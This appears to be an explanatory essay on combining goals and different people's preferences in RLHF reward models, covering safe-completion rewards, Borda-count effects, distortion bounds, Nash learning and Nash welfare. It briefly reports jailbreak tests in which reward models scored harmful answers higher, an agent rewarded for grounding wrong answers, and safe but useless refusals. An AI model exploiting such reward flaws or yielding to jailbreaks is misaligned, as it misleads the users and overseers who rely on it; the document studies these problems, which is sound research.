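Safety is the clearest case for limiting trade-offs between goals. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a reward equal to helpfulness times safety, each scored from 0 to 1. A severe violation gets a safety score of 0, so its reward is 0 however helpful it is. Trade-offs remain in borderline cases, where a fully helpful answer with a safety score of 0.5 earns the same reward as a fully safe answer with a helpfulness score of 0.5.

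A product also gives a safe but useless answer 0, the same score as a dangerous one. OpenAI's helpfulness score reduces this problem by giving credit to refusals that include an explanation and suggest safe alternatives. On requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, OpenAI's method produced safer answers than refusal training in a matched comparison. The method wasn't tested against a version that adds the scores, so the result supports the method as a whole but doesn't show that multiplying is better than adding.

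Some goals matter only once a more important one has been met. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a weighted sum that gave an agent points for grounding its answer even when the answer was wrong. Lowering the weight of the lesser goal may not help if that goal is much easier to meet. In *GDPO*'s maths experiments, cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often answers ran over the length limit.

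Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. With separate normalisation, accuracy on AIME, a hard maths competition, rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. However, a group with no correct answers also gets no length reward, so the model gets no signal from either reward on the hardest questions.

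## Do comparisons show how much different people care?

Reward models usually pool votes from many people without recording who cast them. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes how this could harm users of a chatbot that advises students on college applications. Suppose answer B mentions the Pell Grant, US government aid for students from low-income families, and answer A doesn't. Most users are well off and slightly prefer A, but a minority badly needs the information in B.

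Suppose 70% of students value A one unit above B, and the other 30% value B five units above A. If each student votes according to the Bradley-Terry model, the first group chooses A 73% of the time and the second 0.7%. Together they choose A 51.4% of the time, so the fitted reward is higher for A. But B's average utility is higher by 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.8.

The table shows what happens as the minority's preference gets stronger. Both gaps are A minus B.

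| Minority's preference for B | Pooled vote for A | Fitted reward gap | Average utility gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 59.2% | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 54.8% | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 51.4% | 0.06 | −0.80 |
| 10 | 51.2% | 0.05 | −2.30 |
| 100 | 51.2% | 0.05 | −29.30 |

Once the minority votes for B almost every time, caring more barely changes its votes, because the sigmoid is nearly flat for strong preferences. The fit therefore misses real intensity, which is a different error from the typo example, where agreement showed up as intensity.

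*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) derives a more general version of this result. It assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features, and that the feature differences between compared answers follow a bell curve. The pooled fit then recovers, up to scale, a weighted average of people's utilities. Each person's weight is the average variance of their votes, so people who vote predictably get less weight.

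The people who care most still influence the fit, so Aouad and colleagues go too far in concluding that it ignores them. A person's weight is roughly inversely proportional to the strength of their preferences, so their contribution, which is weight times utility, levels off instead of falling to zero. If one person's utility gaps are typically about 1 and another's are about 100, the second person has about twice the influence of the first.

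### Pooled votes as a Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model fitted to different people's pooled comparisons ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average probability that an answer wins against the others. They assume unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model that can give any answer any reward.

The reason is that the best fit matches each answer's predicted wins to its actual wins. Setting the slope of the Bradley-Terry loss to zero gives, for every answer a,

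sum over b of σ(r(a) − r(b)) = sum over b of P(a beats b)

The left side is larger for answers with higher rewards, and the right side is proportional to the Borda count, so rewards and Borda counts rank the answers in the same order.

A Borda count depends on which other answers are in the pool. Suppose 60% of students prefer A to B, 40% prefer B to A, and everyone always votes for the answer they prefer. With only these two answers, A wins. Now add C, a badly worded version of B. The majority ranks the three answers A, B, C, and the minority ranks them B, C, A. A still wins 60% of its comparisons, but B now wins 40% against A and 100% against C, for an average of 70%. The fitted reward is therefore higher for B, although no student has changed their mind about A and B.

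Voters can exploit this. If the majority claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would win again. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that judges therefore have an incentive to misreport their preferences.

The Borda count can also be seen as replacing each person's utility for an answer with the share of answers that the person ranks lower, then averaging these shares across people. If a person's utilities roughly follow a bell curve, this transform is S-shaped and shrinks extreme values. That hurts the students who need the grant, but Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

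A model fitted to everyone's pooled comparisons normally ranks answers by average utility if people's deviations from that average are independent and identically distributed across answers. But no method that uses only the comparisons can produce this ranking for every population, even with unlimited data.

A reward model can at least detect disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models to predict a distribution of utilities for each answer, using data in which some judges had chosen the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. They tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful response higher 25% of the time. Scoring each answer by the bottom 1% of its predicted distribution cut this to 13% in the better version, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. Scoring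 by the average of the same distribution raised the harmful rate to 32%, so the gain came from avoiding answers that people disagree about. The method is useful for safety, but it doesn't show which side of a disagreement cares more.

### How much average utility can be lost

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the damage using a ratio called distortion. A training method's distortion is the highest average utility that any allowed policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces. It is calculated for the population where this ratio is largest, assuming unlimited votes. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means users may get only half the average utility they could have had.

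They assume that every person's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that a person prefers x to y with probability σ(c × (u(x) − u(y))). The number c is the same for everyone and sets how reliably people choose the answer they value more. If each person votes once and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(c/2) × (1 + exp(−c)) / (1 − exp(−c))

Nash learning from human feedback achieves exactly this bound. It treats training as a game in which two policies compete to win more comparisons, and looks for a policy that no allowed policy beats on average. Such a policy may choose randomly among several answers. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives an example with three types of people, each with a different favourite answer. If the types are almost equally common, reward-based training can produce a policy that always gives one answer, while Nash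 learning produces one that gives each answer about a third of the time.

The table compares Nash learning with training on a fitted reward when there is no limit on how far the policy can move. DPO has the same distortion as reward-based RLHF in this analysis.

| c | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Distortion of Nash learning | Upper bound for RLHF and DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
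| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

For large c, the true worst case for RLHF and DPO is at least about c, roughly twice that of Nash learning.

Noisier choices lead to less distortion because how often people choose each option reflects how strongly they prefer it. Someone who barely prefers A will sometimes choose B, while someone who strongly prefers A almost never will. As c grows and choices become less noisy, both choose A every time, and their votes look the same. But with a small c, each vote provides less information, so training needs more votes.

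If one person voted on the same pair many times, independently each time, the log-odds of those votes would show how strong that person's preference is. Pooling single votes from different people loses most of this information. A 50–50 split could mean that everyone is indifferent, that two equal groups have strong opposite preferences, or that a small group with a strong preference is offsetting a large group with a weak preference the other way.

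Gölz and colleagues build their lower bound from the last of these cases. For example, let c be 5, and suppose that 2.5% of people value one special answer at 1 and every other answer at 0. The other 97.5% value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.01. Every pair of answers then gets an even vote, so no one can tell from the votes which answer is special, even though its average utility is about 0.025 and that of the others is about 0.010. Nearly everyone in this extreme population is almost indifferent, so typical losses may be much smaller.

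RLHF can do far worse when a KL limit keeps the policy near its starting point. Gölz and colleagues construct cases in which RLHF's distortion grows exponentially with c, while Nash learning keeps the same bound. In these cases, most comparisons involve an answer that the starting model almost never gives. The reward model fits those comparisons well but misranks the two answers that the policy can choose between.

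In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues trace this exponential growth to a mismatch between the distribution of compared answers and that of the starting model's answers. When the two distributions match, RLHF with clipped rewards comes within a constant factor of the best possible distortion. Developers who collect votes on the starting model's own answers therefore avoid this exponential growth, but they still face the loss that comes from pooling.

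A chatbot can also give different answers to different people, which reduces the need to weigh one person's preferences against another's. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) train a policy that knows which groups each user belongs to. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person for training. The distortion for the worst-off group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning, which uses the same mix of answers for everyone. Their theory predicts a distortion close to 1 when nearly everyone in a group shares a favourite and the policy is free to give it. In the college example, a chatbot that knew students' family incomes could mention the grant to those who need it.

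### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues keep a single reward model and anonymous votes but change the loss. Their sign estimator counts the votes that contradict the reward model's ranking, regardless of the size of the reward gap. This count has no useful gradient for training, so in practice they replace it with a sigmoid that becomes steeper during training.

The method is guaranteed to rank answers by average utility if, for every pair of answers, people's utility gaps are spread symmetrically around the average gap. Votes then split evenly when the average gap is zero. Raising the average gap makes everyone more likely to choose the answer with the higher average utility, so the majority always favours that answer.

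The gaps in the college example aren't symmetric around their average of −0.8, because 70% of students are 1.8 above it and 30% are 4.2 below it. A narrow majority of votes goes to A, so the sign estimator also picks A. Aouad and colleagues introduce the problem with a similar two-group example, and their method doesn't solve that example either.

The sign estimator and the usual loss both follow the majority on any single pair, but they can differ when one reward model has to fit many pairs at once. The usual loss is fitted to match the size of every vote share, and differences between people distort some shares more than others. The sign estimator doesn't use these sizes, so it is more robust, but in general it recovers only the order of the answers. If utility is a weighted sum of features and the compared pairs are varied enough, the order also determines the relative sizes of the gaps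 in utility between answers. The guaranteed error then shrinks with the cube root of the number of votes, so halving it takes eight times as many votes.

To test the method, Aouad and colleagues simulated 200 people from survey answers. GPT-4o-mini, a language model from OpenAI, estimated how likely each simulated person was to prefer one answer to another, across 43,834 pairs. The usual loss gave a different ranking from the population's average utility on about 12% of pairs, compared with about 8% for the sign estimator. The angle between the estimated and true feature weights was 63° with the usual loss and 41° with the sign estimator. The sign estimator also did better than a method that used each voter's identity to sort people into two, three or five groups.

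These simulated people didn't satisfy the symmetry condition exactly, which is encouraging. But their utilities came from a fitted model that used the same features as the estimators. Language models may also imitate ordinary differences of taste better than the rare, urgent needs that cause the most trouble.

### Asking people what they would pay

A developer can ask labellers how strongly they prefer an answer instead of inferring it from votes, as Whitfill and Slocum did when they asked them what they would pay for the better answer.

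Whitfill and Slocum collected more than 25,000 such judgements from five labellers, none of whom paid the amounts they stated. The labellers reported that stating an amount added 6–10% to the time each comparison took. One gave a value of 6.34 for replacing an error message with an explanation of data structures, and one gave 0.13 for a more formal explanation of the term "nuclear family". In ordinary comparison data, each improvement would count as one win.

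Their version of DPO minimises

(βh − w)²

where w is the stated payment and h, as in the IPO loss, measures how far training has moved the odds towards the better answer. Unlike in IPO, the target depends on how much the labeller cares. In a simulation where another reward model supplied exact gaps, the trained policy earned about 50% more reward than one trained with DPO. It also did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after 14,000.

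The results with real labels were less striking.

| Measure | DPO | Trained on payments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ranks the preferred answer higher | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by stated payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, substantive improvements only | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, stylistic improvements only | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The pattern fits the aim of the method, which does better on pairs with larger payments but loses some accuracy on style. But overall accuracy was barely above chance for both methods, and results varied widely with β. When β was 0.01, the payment-weighted score was 47.2% with DPO and 75.6% with payments. When β was 0.25, the scores were 22.8% and 28.2%. The score was higher with payments each time, so payments probably carry useful information, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

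### Whose dollar counts for more?

Payments also depend on wealth. In the college example, suppose each student in the majority would pay $2 to leave out the Pell Grant, and each student in the minority would pay $4 to include it. The minority, who need the grant, care five times as much but offer only twice as much because they have less to spend. Averaged over all students, the payments are 0.7 × $2 = $1.40 for leaving it out and 0.3 × $4 = $1.20 for including it, so A ranks higher by payment even though B has the higher average utility.

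Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeller's payments by that labeller's standard deviation. They justify this with their result that multiplying all rewards by a constant changes nothing. But that result applies only when the constant is the same for everyone, and dividing each labeller's payments by a different number changes how much each person counts.

Dividing each labeller's payments by their spread may still be an improvement. If one labeller's payments are spread more widely than another's only because of wealth, the division removes the effect of wealth. But if low-income students have more at stake on most questions, the division removes that difference too. Whitfill and Slocum avoid part of this problem because they aim to learn the preferences of a single developer, with labellers as stand-ins, but a developer who wants to serve the public can't avoid it.

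Response times may also show how much people care. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use a standard model from psychology in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold for one answer or the other. The evidence builds up faster when the person cares more. If response times are ignored, the choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. With a threshold of 1, people whose utility gaps are 5 and 10 both choose their preferred answer more than 99.99% of the time, but the person with the gap of 10 takes about half as long. Under this model, one anonymous, timed choice per person is enough to recover the average utility, which brings the distortion down to 1.

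Echenique and colleagues tested this on 98 people choosing between smaller payments now and larger ones later. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the average of the individual preferences, their estimate reached about 0.998, while the usual fit levelled off at about 0.993. Both are close to 1. Choosing between two sums of money is also much simpler than judging two long answers, where a slow response may mean only that the person was reading.

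All of these measures need something to be the same for everyone before they can put different people on one scale.

| Evidence | What must be the same for everyone |
| --- | --- |
| Repeated votes | How noisily people judge |
| Response times | How much evidence they need before deciding |
| Payments | How much an extra dollar matters |
| Payments divided by each person's spread | How widely their real stakes vary |

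Decision theory doesn't supply the missing unit, because people's choices among lotteries don't link the scale of one person's utilities to another's. *Compromise by "multimatum"* (2026) argues that any theory of compromise needs such a link. Its theory scores an outcome for each person by the share of possible outcomes that person likes less. The Borda count uses the same kind of score but averages it across people, whereas this theory chooses the outcome whose lowest score is highest. In both cases, the unit depends on which alternatives are listed.

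### Adding logarithms of utilities

Nash welfare avoids having to choose a common unit. The formula, as *S2T-RLHF* (2026) gives it, is

sum over people of log(u − d)

where u is a person's utility and d is the utility that the person would get if there were no agreement. As when a developer combines goals by adding logarithms, changing one person's unit doesn't change which option is best. Nash welfare takes its name from John Nash's theory of bargaining, and Nash learning takes its name from his theory of equilibrium in games. They are separate ideas.

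Suppose most students value answer A at 3 and answer B at 2, while the minority value A at 1 and B at 6, with zero meaning no answer. The table shows the averages across students when the minority's unit or zero changes. Averaging ranks the answers in the same order as adding.

| Minority's values for A and B | Average utility, A and B | Average logarithm, A and B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 6 | 2.40 and **3.20** | 0.77 and **1.02** |
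| 0.1 and 0.6 | **2.13** and 1.58 | 0.08 and **0.33** |
| 11 and 16 | 5.40 and **6.20** | **1.49** and 1.32 |

Changing the unit of the minority's utilities reverses only the ranking by average utility, while moving their zero point reverses only the ranking by average logarithm. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) reports that within a standard family of welfare formulas, only the sum of logarithms doesn't depend on each person's unit, and only the plain sum doesn't depend on each person's zero point.

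A developer who adds logarithms therefore has to choose a zero for every person, which means choosing a reference outcome, as with the log-sigmoid. This choice can give a group a veto. If the developer used A as the zero because it is the chatbot's current answer, B would be ruled out, since it leaves the majority one unit worse off and a negative number has no real logarithm. If the zero were the outcome where the chatbot gives no answer, both A and B would be allowed.

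When a policy can mix answers, the logarithm also has to come after averaging over the answers each person might get. Suppose 70% of people value only A and 30% value only B. Taking logarithms of the value of each single answer gives minus infinity for both, because each is worthless to someone. If the policy gives A with probability p, the calculation should instead be

0.7 × log p + 0.3 × log(1 − p)

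This is highest when p is 0.7, so each group gets its answer in proportion to its size. The result is the same whether the minority cares as much as the majority or a thousand times more. A plain sum would always give A in the first case and always give B in the second. Arbitrary units and real differences in how much people care have the same effect on the numbers, so the logarithm removes both.

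Nash welfare also needs more information than developers usually collect. They have to know each person's utilities, or at least each group's, before taking logarithms, and pooled anonymous votes don't provide those utilities.
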